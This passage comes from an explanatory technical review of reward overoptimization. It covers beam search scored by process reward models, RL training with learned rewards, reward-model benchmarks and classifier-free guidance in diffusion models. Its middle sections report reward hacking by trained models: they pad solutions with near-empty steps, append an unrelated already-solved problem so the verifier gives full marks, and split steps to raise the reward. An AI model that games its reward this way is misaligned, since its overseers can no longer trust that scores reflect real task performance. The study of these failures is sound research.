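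The prediction also depends on the pool containing only one correct candidate, however large it gets. If the share of correct candidates stayed fixed, a larger pool would never lower accuracy, because the noise is independent of quality.

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable the language model finds its own text. The other was a process reward model trained on mathematics. Accuracy was as follows:

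| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With the same models and the same search, the process reward model produced gains where perplexity produced no change or a loss. The losses were no more than about 1.5 times their standard errors, so they are uncertain. When Mistral answered biology questions, the top two perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections, so many of the choices were close to random. On one question, the search rejected the correct path over a difference of 0.009.

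The experiment doesn't really test the formula, because the team couldn't observe $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ and inferred the largest useful width from the results. The team also found no turning point for the process reward model. At width 4, one run on one subject took about a week on a single GPU, so the team stopped at 16 candidates per selection, far fewer than the 256 that Snell and colleagues reached.

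### What goes wrong with nearly perfect scores

Beam search can fail even if the process reward model makes no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here with strings of 20 binary digits that are all equally likely under the reference model. A string that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Every string that starts with 1 earns 1/512.

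The average reward after starting with 0 is 1/1,024, and after starting with 1 it is 1/512. A beam of up to 512 paths therefore drops every string that starts with 0, and the search ends with a reward of 1/512. Best-of-1,024 uses roughly the same amount of compute and finds a string with the full reward 39% of the time. The beam's scores are exact, but they measure the average reward of random continuations, and the aim is to find the best continuation. Snell and colleagues' process reward model estimates the same kind of average.

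Small errors can also build up over a long output. Suppose the goal is to sample random strings of a's and b's, and the process reward model overrates every string that ends in a by 10%. A method that adds one letter at a time, in proportion to these scores, chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,240 a's, but correct sampling would almost always produce between 4,850 and 5,150.

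Rohatgi and colleagues address this with an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It adds a token with probability proportional to the token's reference probability times the score of the longer text, and deletes the last token with probability proportional to the score of the current text. If the score reflects a bad token only one step after it was added, VGB can still delete that token.

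VGB's output distribution provably converges to exact exponential tilting if the scores of unfinished outputs are within a fixed factor of their true values and the reward for finished outputs is exact. The time to produce a finished output grows roughly with the cube of its length. In small tests on bracket strings and Python test cases, VGB generally came closer to the target distribution than sampling without backtracking, but usually used more computation.

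The condition on finished outputs matters most for overoptimization. If a learned reward model scores those outputs, VGB converges to a distribution tilted by the model's scores, including their errors. Backtracking corrects for errors in scoring unfinished outputs, but it doesn't remove the overoptimization caused by errors in scoring finished ones.

### Guarantees for beam search

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separate the same two kinds of error in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. They analyse a beam search that ranks unfinished answers by the language model's estimated probabilities and uses the reward model only to choose among the finished ones. If the right next token has probability $1/C$ at every step, ordinary beam search can need a number of samples per step proportional to $C^2$, because with fewer samples, unlikely tokens that happen to appear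 can crowd out the right one. Ignoring tokens that appear too rarely reduces this to roughly $C$.

For this improved search, the shortfall in true reward is at most

$$\text{search error} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}} + 2\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is its error on the best answer, and $1/\bar C$ is the reference model's probability of writing that whole answer. The search error shrinks exponentially with more samples per step, but more samples don't shrink the other two terms.

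The last term can be large for long answers. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the right token has a probability of 0.8 at every step. The term is 0.19 for 20 steps and 1.7 for 40 steps, which makes the guarantee useless at 40 steps because rewards can't exceed 1. He et al. also construct problems on which reward model errors cause losses of this order.

Best-of-n has a similar error term. In the bound of Huang and colleagues, reward model errors contribute $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, and best-of-n needs an $n$ of about $\bar C$ to find the best answer. So beam search can need far fewer samples on long answers, but its guarantee gives no extra protection from the reward model's errors. The guarantee also assumes that the beginning of the best answer is always more probable than any other beginning of the same length, which may not hold for hard problems.

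### How much depends on the search, and how much on the scorer

Search also helps current reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) paused 64 attempts at a hard problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A small network scored the unfinished attempts using the model's internal activity. Of 64 continuations from the highest-scoring attempt, 87.5% solved the problem, compared with 6.2% of independent attempts.

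The gain over the whole competition was much smaller. Yang and colleagues' full method, Gambit, regularly replaces the lowest-scoring attempts with new continuations of the highest-scoring ones. It was up to 3.3 points more accurate on AIME 2025 than methods that only drop weak attempts. They delay the first replacements because early scores are noisy, and they warn that relying on a single unfinished attempt easily leads to confident wrong answers. With the same scorer, answers got worse when the search kept copying only the top one or two attempts, so using the scores more greedily was enough to cause the harm.

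Yu and colleagues found that following a verifier's scores less strictly helped. Instead of always keeping the highest-scoring paths, they chose paths at random with a preference for high scores. With the same verifier, this raised the share of selections that kept a sound path by 2 to 12 percentage points.

The choice of reward model can matter at least as much as the search method. Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on a public set of human labels, and even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspect this happened because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4, whose solutions differ from PaLM 2's. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares differently trained process reward models in the same beam search. With 12 continuations per path, search with the best reward model was 4.9 points more accurate on two mathematics benchmarks than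 search with one trained only on final answers. Search with a reward model trained on pseudo-labels for the steps did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, improved beam search with a verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging a step. This verifier outperformed those that give a score directly. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, lists reward quality and compute as the two main bottlenecks of tree search.

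The scorer probably matters more than the search method. A poor scorer fails even under best-of-n, and no search method can remove the errors it makes on finished answers. With the same scorer, though, those errors can hurt beam search at a budget where best-of-n still improves, as happened on the easy MATH questions. Beam search can also discard good solutions before they are complete, which best-of-n can't. It isn't clear how far a better scorer would postpone the decline, because Snell and colleagues ran their large searches with only one process reward model, and Dalal and colleagues compared scorers only in small searches.

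## Why do reward models that rerank well fail as training rewards?

Process reward models can improve best-of-n and beam search on mathematics, but training on the same kind of score can ruin a model. Jiaxuan Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, where they used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with known answers. (This is not the Leo Gao of the 2022 scaling experiment.) Every run used a success reward, which checks the final answer. Some runs added a learned reward, either an outcome reward model's score for the whole solution or a process reward model's score for each step.

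The table gives accuracy on MATH, with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and with random sampling. Clip and Delta are the team's two fixes for the process reward.

| Reward used in training | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success reward only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success and outcome reward | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success and process reward | 11.2% | 14.7% |
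| Success and process reward, with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Success and process reward, with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Success and process reward, with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The outcome reward made no difference, probably because the success reward already contained the same information. The unmodified process reward left the model much worse than before training, even though the table's figures come from the end of the first pass through the data, before accuracy fell further.

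The trained model had learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote very short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", followed by single words and emoji. The process reward model scored each early step above 0.9 and each of the meaningless later ones between 0.1 and 0.2. The solution earned a return of 146, so it must have had well over 100 steps, since no step can score above 1.

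### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

With $p_k$ for the score of step $k$ and $K$ for the number of steps, the training objective for one solution was

$$5\cdot\text{correct} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k - 0.1\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A correct final answer was worth 5 points, so six empty steps with scores of 0.9 were worth more than solving the problem. Scores can't be negative, so extra steps never lower the sum, and if each one earns at least some small amount, the sum grows with every step up to the length limit. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because a return of 146 would outweigh the penalty for a KL divergence of more than 1,400 nats.

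The team's labelling method probably made padding more attractive. To train the process reward model, they had a 7-billion-parameter model continue from each step eight times, and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty step usually leaves the chance of success unchanged, so even a perfectly accurate model of these labels would give it a high score. Much of the fault therefore lies in adding up the scores rather than in the scores themselves.

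Clip replaces each score with

$$\min(p_k - \eta,\ 0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a step that scored 0.95 now earns 0, and one that scored 0.13 loses 0.77. The highest possible total is 0, so an extra step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the success reward already covers it. Suppose a solution has five steps and the first four score 0.98, 0.97, 0.13 and 0.12. Their rewards are 0.01, 0.84, 0.01 and 0.12, which add up to 0.98, the score of the first step. The intermediate scores always cancel, so the total never exceeds 1 however many steps there are.

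PPO credits each step with all the reward from that step onwards. For the second step, this is 0.84 + 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.97, which is its own score. So although the second step's reward is 0.84 because the third step is bad, good steps still get more credit than bad ones under Delta. A step just no longer gains anything from the steps that follow it.

Simpler repairs were less reliable. Standardizing the process scores gave a greedy accuracy of 29.7% after two passes through the data but only 12.4% after five. The team also altered a correct solution by repeating its last sentence. With enough repetitions, the altered version still scored higher than the original, whether the total was divided by the number of steps or reduced by a growing penalty for each step.

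Together, Clip and Delta turned the process reward from a serious problem into a slight advantage. With random sampling, six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher on MATH than with the success reward alone. With greedy decoding, five of the six gained less than a point and the other lost 0.4.

### Does reranking use the same reward?

The reranking and training results aren't fully comparable. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that such reward models help at inference, and don't rerank solutions with their own. Rerankers also tend to combine step scores differently than training does, commonly using the lowest score, the product of all the scores or, as in the PaLM 2 search experiments, the last step's score.

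Summing step scores instead of taking the lowest one can reverse the ranking of two solutions. Suppose a solution has four good steps that score 0.95 each, and a padded version adds 20 empty steps that score 0.13 each. Padding raises the sum from 3.8 to 6.4 but reduces the lowest score from 0.95 to 0.13. A reranker that used the sum would also choose the padded version if it were among the candidates. Part of the apparent difference between selection and training therefore comes from combining the same step scores into a reward in different ways.

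*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) largely avoids this problem. The setting is ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has at most 30 actions to complete a household task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The paper's method, AgentPRM, uses a process reward model to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed if it takes a given action. For best-of-n, the agent draws n responses at every turn and takes the one with the highest score. For training, online DPO uses the same model to rank two responses to the same situation. Neither use adds up scores across turns.

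The starting agent, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, completed 64.9% of 134 unfamiliar games. Using a reward model to select the best of 16 responses at each turn raised this to 67.9%, or four more games. Training the agent against the same reward model raised it to 73.9%, or 12 more games than the starting agent. So a reward model that works for selection can work better for training, at least if training stops in time.

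Stopping training in time was important. In a run with a process reward model trained on 10,000 attempts at the games, the success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% after 400 training steps, even though the process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on separate parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once overoptimization began, but all their scores kept rising too.

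Best-of-n did not show a similar fall with up to 32 responses per turn. It helped the early agents considerably and the later ones less, which Choudhury attributes partly to a lack of room for improvement and partly to overoptimization. Choosing among 32 responses can add up to 2.5 nats of KL divergence at each turn, or about 37 nats over a typical game of 15 turns. The total divergence from the reference model therefore doesn't explain why training eventually failed and best-of-n didn't.

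The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the paper gives both 10,000 and 70,000 as the number of attempts behind its main results. More data may have made the reward model in the best-of-n tests harder to exploit. However, the fall during training can't come from summing rewards over steps, because the reward involved no such sum.

### Finding a rare error and making it common

A bounded reward for the whole solution can also fail. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that judge each step of a solution in writing and then give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole. They used the verdict as a reward of 1 or 0 to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's value function.

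Without rules about the format of the answer, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave the whole response full marks. With two of the reward models, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. With a third, which gave only the final verdict, training was smooth until around step 400, then suddenly collapsed.

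Training is much more vulnerable than best-of-n to an exploit like this, because best-of-n can't make an answer more than n times as likely. If the reference model produces the exploit once in 100,000 answers, best-of-64 returns it at most 0.064% of the time, even if the exploit always gets the highest score.

Now suppose the exploit's reward is higher than that of every other answer by 15 times the KL penalty strength $\beta$. For example, its lead could be 1.5 points with a $\beta$ of 0.1. Exponential tilting multiplies its odds by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so its probability becomes

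$$\frac{10^{-5}\,e^{15}}{10^{-5}\,e^{15} + (1-10^{-5})} \approx 0.97.$$

Best-of-64 would return the exploit in about 640 of a million answers, compared with about 970,000 under tilting. Best-of-n would need about 350,000 candidates per prompt to return the exploit as often as tilting does.

A real training run has to sample the exploit before it can amplify it. If the probability of sampling it stayed at one in 100,000 per answer, the PPO run of Dubois and colleagues, with about 20,000 answers, would have had only an 18% chance of sampling it at least once. But Rahman and colleagues sampled about 4,000 solutions per step (16 for each of 256 problems), which would give an 87% chance after 50 steps and 98% after 100.

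This also means two runs with the same reward can turn out very differently, depending on when each happens to sample the exploit. A late discovery could explain the sudden collapse around step 400, though the study doesn't test this.

Training can also find exploits without such luck, because some can develop gradually. In one variant, Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the share of steps judged correct and 60% on the verdict. If a solution has one wrong step out of ten, splitting each of the nine good steps into four raises the share from 90% to 97%. The model learned to do this, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps by training step 270. Each small increase in the number of steps could raise the reward slightly, so the model didn't have to find the full exploit all at once.

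Another variant divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model then put its whole solution into a single step, which earned the full step reward if the reward model judged it correct. Both variants had bounded rewards, but the model still learned to exploit how they combined step judgements.

The same kind of reward model worked well under stricter rules that allowed only one final answer and nothing after it. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% before RL to 47.4% with the best reward model, compared with 43.9% for a model trained by checking against the correct answers. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 problems, but the learned reward was also ahead on all six when the team averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. A learned process reward can therefore work in training, but its success can depend on the surrounding rules.

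DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, listed process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers considered these models good at reranking answers and guiding search, but found their benefits in large-scale RL too limited to justify the extra computation. They also warned that a learned process reward leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes more resources and complicates training.

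The problem persists in newer models. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers using software tools. They combined a reward for the finished edit with a process reward, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgment of every turn. When the process reward had a fixed weight, that reward kept rising while the quality of the finished edits fell. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 after training on the final result alone, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of budget before finishing, compared with 0.3%.

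Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score only with scores at the same turn in other attempts, so the agent couldn't increase its reward just by adding average turns. A more likely explanation for the unfinished attempts is that inspecting more footage looks sensible at each turn, even when the agent has already seen enough. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero partway through training lowered the share of unfinished attempts to 6.2% and gave the best overall results.

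### Why ranking accuracy is a poor guide to training

The best reranker may not be the best training reward, even when one score covers the whole answer in both uses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared 17 reward models in best-of-16 and PPO, both with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the reward models were built on Tulu models and trained on preferences for the same collection of prompts that PPO used. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead, and two were built on Tulu but trained only on other prompts.

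| Reward models | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Llama (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, other prompts only (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so their numbers are comparable only within a column. The three reward models built on Llama were the best rerankers, but they did worse in PPO than all nine in the first row. The best reranker scored 56.4 in best-of-16, but PPO training with it produced a score of 54.5, hardly above the 54.1 the language model scored before training. One of the weakest rerankers in the first row scored 48.0 in best-of-16 and produced a PPO score of 60.2.

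The two reward models trained on other prompts also lagged in PPO, but this is less surprising because they were mediocre rerankers. The evidence for the effect of the base model is more striking, but it comes from only three reward models, all built on one alternative base. The two base models are also closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both derive from the same original Llama model.

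Training for too long doesn't fully explain these results, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. A model that improved and later got worse would be scored at its peak. With the Llama-based reward models, training seems to have produced little improvement at any point.

One possible reason is that reward models slightly favour text from the model they are built on, as Malik and colleagues found in a separate test with eight language models. In best-of-16, all the candidates come from Tulu, so a preference for Llama's style has limited effect. PPO can shift the policy's style towards Llama's and earn reward for doing so, though Malik and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

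Another possible cause is the spread of the scores. Malik and colleagues point to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that training depends on how much a reward model's scores vary between answers to the same prompt, as well as on its accuracy. This spread doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks, but in KL-penalized RL, dividing all the scores by ten changes the optimal policy in the same way as making the penalty ten times stronger.

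For example, suppose two reward models rank answers identically and have Gaussian scores, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, exponential tilting against the first raises the average proxy reward by two standard deviations, while tilting against the second raises it by only 0.2 standard deviations. The second reward model is just as good for reranking but barely changes the language model. This is underoptimization, but a developer who looks only at the final quality could mistake it for overoptimization.

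A small spread in scores probably isn't the whole explanation for the Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues also ran them with the KL penalty reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, which affects the ideal solution in the same way as spreading the scores out by about 54%, but the gap remained. GRPO also removes much of the difference in scale by dividing by the standard deviation within each group of answers, so a small spread should matter less there.

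In *ScalePRM* too, a reward model's accuracy at finding mistakes didn't predict how well it worked in training. The reward model that gave only short judgements scored 67.5 on a benchmark for locating the first wrong step in a solution, and the one that explained its judgements scored 65.7. But training with the one that explained its judgements gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the other.

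In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) report that top reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench, an older test of ranking accuracy, tended to give worse results after RL. They proposed a benchmark that includes best-of-n with up to 32 answers, partly because they expected it to move about as far from the reference model as PPO does. This seems doubtful, since RL usually moves a model much further than the 2.5 nats that best-of-32 can reach. Even with at most 32 candidates, though, the benchmark exposed some overoptimization. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

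The most controlled comparison of accuracy comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They optimized the Llama model against every reward model using best-of-n and PPO, and measured how much of the possible improvement in gold reward optimizing against each proxy achieved.

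More accurate proxies generally did better, but the rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and only 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results under either method. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to best-of-n being more local and stable. Their PPO runs had no KL penalty, which may have made the results harder to predict than in ordinary training.

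They also found that the two methods depend on the proxy's accuracy at different levels of answer quality. The most informative tests for best-of-n measured how well the proxy told middling answers from poor ones, while those for PPO measured how well it told very good answers from middling ones. This makes sense if training moves the model towards high-scoring answers, where the proxy must distinguish real improvements from errors. A standard accuracy test can miss a weakness there if most of its pairs contain an obviously bad answer.

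A proxy's accuracy on one type of prompt also predicted its results on that type less well under PPO training than under best-of-n. For mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.61 under best-of-n but only about 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that prompts of different types influence one another during PPO, which can't happen in best-of-n.

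## What happens to images as the guidance scale rises?

Raising the guidance scale strengthens the prompt's influence at inference time, and an operator can choose a different scale for every picture. Guidance changes every step of generation, while best-of-n picks among finished pictures, so guidance can produce pictures that the unguided model would almost never generate.

### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

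The original version, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, uses a separate classifier. They trained it on noisy pictures to predict a label $c$, such as a breed of dog. At every step, they calculated how to change the pixels to raise the label's log probability fastest, and adjusted the diffusion model's noise estimate accordingly. With $x_t$ for the noisy picture at step $t$, $\sigma_t$ for its noise level and $\epsilon$ for the noise estimate, the adjusted estimate is

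$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) - w\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t).$$

The sampler removes the estimated noise, so this moves the image towards ones that the classifier labels more confidently as $c$. The guidance scale is $w$.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. They trained a single diffusion network with labels but left the label out for a random 10% to 50% of the training pictures, with 10% and 20% working best. The network can then estimate the noise with the label or without it, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

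$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This is the unconditional prediction plus $w$ times the difference that the label makes. The same formula works for text prompts. At a scale of 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at 1 it generates normally from the prompt. Above 1, the sampler goes further than either estimate. If the noise estimate for some pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the combined estimate is 0.3 at a scale of 1 and 0.95 at a scale of 7.5. (Ho and Salimans count from zero, so the scales given here are one higher than theirs.)

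### The sharpened target

By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. A model that can generate pictures with and without a prompt therefore contains an implicit classifier, and the difference between its two noise estimates is, up to a scale factor, that classifier's gradient. Both kinds of guidance aim at the same distribution:

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w = p(x)\,e^{\,w\log p(c\mid x)}.$$

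This is exponential tilting again, apart from a normalizing constant. The unconditional model is the reference, $\log p(c\mid x)$ is the score, and $1/w$ replaces $\beta$. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, the first gets 1.8 times the weight of the second at a scale of 1, and 19 times at a scale of 5.

The scale therefore acts roughly as an inverse temperature on the classifier. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains why this reading isn't rigorous. Lowering a classifier's temperature means raising its probabilities to the power $w$ and then rescaling them to add up to 1. The rescaling factor differs from picture to picture, and guidance leaves it out. Suppose there are two labels, the scale is 5, and the classifier gives the wanted label a probability of 0.9 for one picture and 0.99 for another. With rescaling,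 these become 0.99998 and almost exactly 1, which leaves little reason to prefer either picture. Without rescaling, they become 0.59 and 0.95, so guidance keeps pushing towards the picture with the higher probability.

The sampler doesn't reach the sharpened target exactly, even with perfect noise estimates. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain that a correct sampler would need the target distribution with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to $p(x)$ and $p(x\mid c)$ separately and sharpens the result, which gives a different distribution. They work this out for an example in which $x$ is a single number, with variance 2 in general and variance 1 given the prompt. DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh randomness at each step, and DDIM, which doesn't, both miss the target:

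| Guidance scale | Variance of target | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

Both samplers lose more variety than the target requires, and DDIM loses far more.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact distribution for samplers without added randomness. It is the sharpened target multiplied by

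$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,w(w-1)\int g^2(s)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_s(x_s\mid c)-\nabla\log p_s(x_s)\big\|^2\,ds\right),$$

where $g^2(s)$ is the rate at which the diffusion process adds noise at time $s$ and the integral follows the path that leads to the finished picture. Pictures become less likely if the predictions with and without the prompt disagreed strongly along the way.

One test of the formula used ten possible outputs spaced evenly around a circle, with a prompt that made each of four neighbouring outputs twice as likely as each of the other six. The sharpened target gives those four equal probability. At a guidance scale of 3, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common, and at a scale of 9 only 10% as often. By then, guidance had almost eliminated the outer two of the four, although they fitted the prompt as well as the middle two.

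### Is this optimization of a learned reward?

Classifier guidance optimizes a proxy reward, the classifier's log probability, by following its gradient at every step. Ho and Salimans compare this to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a picture to fool a classifier. They raise the possibility that classifier guidance does well on standard image metrics because those metrics also depend on a classifier.

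The classifier limits the quality of guided samples. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, tested this on two classes of numbers, clustered around −1 and 1. Changing only the classifier, with the same diffusion model and starting noise, produced entirely different samples. With a linear classifier and a guidance scale of 1, a noticeable share of the samples for one class landed in the other's cluster. They conclude that a misleading classifier can make the samples arbitrarily bad.

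Any differentiable reward can replace the classifier. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, assuming that realistic pictures occupy a small subspace of all possible pixel combinations. If the reward's gradient points out of that subspace, adding it directly at each step leaves the samples well outside, even though the diffusion model pulls them back. They call this reward over-optimization. Calculating the gradient through the model's estimate of the finished picture provably keeps the added gradient inside the subspace, but it doesn't help with errors in the reward on realistic pictures.

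Classifier-free guidance is only analogous to optimizing a learned reward. Its implicit classifier comes from the generator and isn't trained to predict what people like. That classifier may not even exist, because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two neural networks' noise estimates is generally not the gradient of any function. Even if the classifier is well defined, they see no guarantee that inverting a generator with Bayes' rule produces a good one. The analogy is still useful because the prompt's influence on the noise estimate is an imperfect signal of what fits the prompt, and a high guidance scale amplifies the signal's errors along with what it gets right.

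### Guidance by CLIP in GLIDE

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (*GLIDE*, 2021) trained a text-to-image diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters and used it to compare guidance by a learned score with classifier-free guidance. The learned score came from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions a high similarity score. CLIP guidance follows the gradient of that similarity, just as classifier guidance follows the gradient of a log probability.

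CLIP guidance raised the average CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but it did worse on measures of realism and variety. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the evaluation CLIP model. A different CLIP model guided the sampler, but half of its training data came from the same dataset, so the two models probably shared errors.

To find out, the team asked people to compare pictures, using the scale that raters liked best for each method (3 for classifier-free guidance and 2 for CLIP guidance). They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses:

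| Guidance | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Under the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 71% of the time on realism and 62% on caption match. CLIP guidance still improved caption match, which CLIP measures, and would beat unguided pictures on it 69% of the time. On realism, which CLIP doesn't measure directly, it would win only 52% of the time. The human ratings show that the CLIP score overstated the quality of CLIP-guided pictures, but they don't establish that adversarial examples were the reason.

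Reranking with CLIP followed a similar pattern. It made pictures from DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI model, fit their captions better but look no more realistic. Without reranking, raters preferred GLIDE's pictures to DALL-E's 80% of the time for caption match and 84% for realism. When CLIP reranked DALL-E's pictures, raters preferred GLIDE's 69% of the time for caption match and 87% for realism.

### How the measurements change with the scale

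The usual measure of distance from real images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) defines it as the discrepancy between generated and reference pictures in the feature space of Inception, an image classifier. A lower FID is better. FID compares whole collections, so it gets worse if the pictures look wrong or are too much alike. It also depends on the number of pictures, so values from different studies aren't comparable.

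Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures at each scale with a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They also calculated the Inception score, which is high when Inception labels the pictures with high confidence.

| Guidance scale | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

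As the guidance scale rises, FID falls to its minimum at a scale of only 1.3 and then climbs, while the Inception score keeps rising. At higher scales, individual pictures looked better but there was less variety among them, and strongly guided ones had saturated colours. A rising FID therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people like the individual pictures less. GLIDE had its best FID at a scale of 1.5, but its raters preferred pictures generated at 3.

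Jiang and Ma measured much higher scales on three versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available text-to-image models. They generated 1,000 pictures per setting from captions of real photographs. Besides FID and the CLIP score, they used ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. With ordinary, constant guidance and eight sampling steps, they found:

| Model and measure | Scale 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 23 |
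|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, CLIP score | 30.2 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| SD 2.1, CLIP score | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| SDXL, CLIP score | 30.7 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| SD 1.5, ImageReward | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| SD 2.1, ImageReward | −0.26 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | −0.35 | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.05 | −0.72 |
| SD 1.5, FID | 74 | 68 | 69 | 72 | 82 |
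| SD 2.1, FID | 73 | 67 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| SDXL, FID | 91 | 73 | 73 | 79 | 105 |

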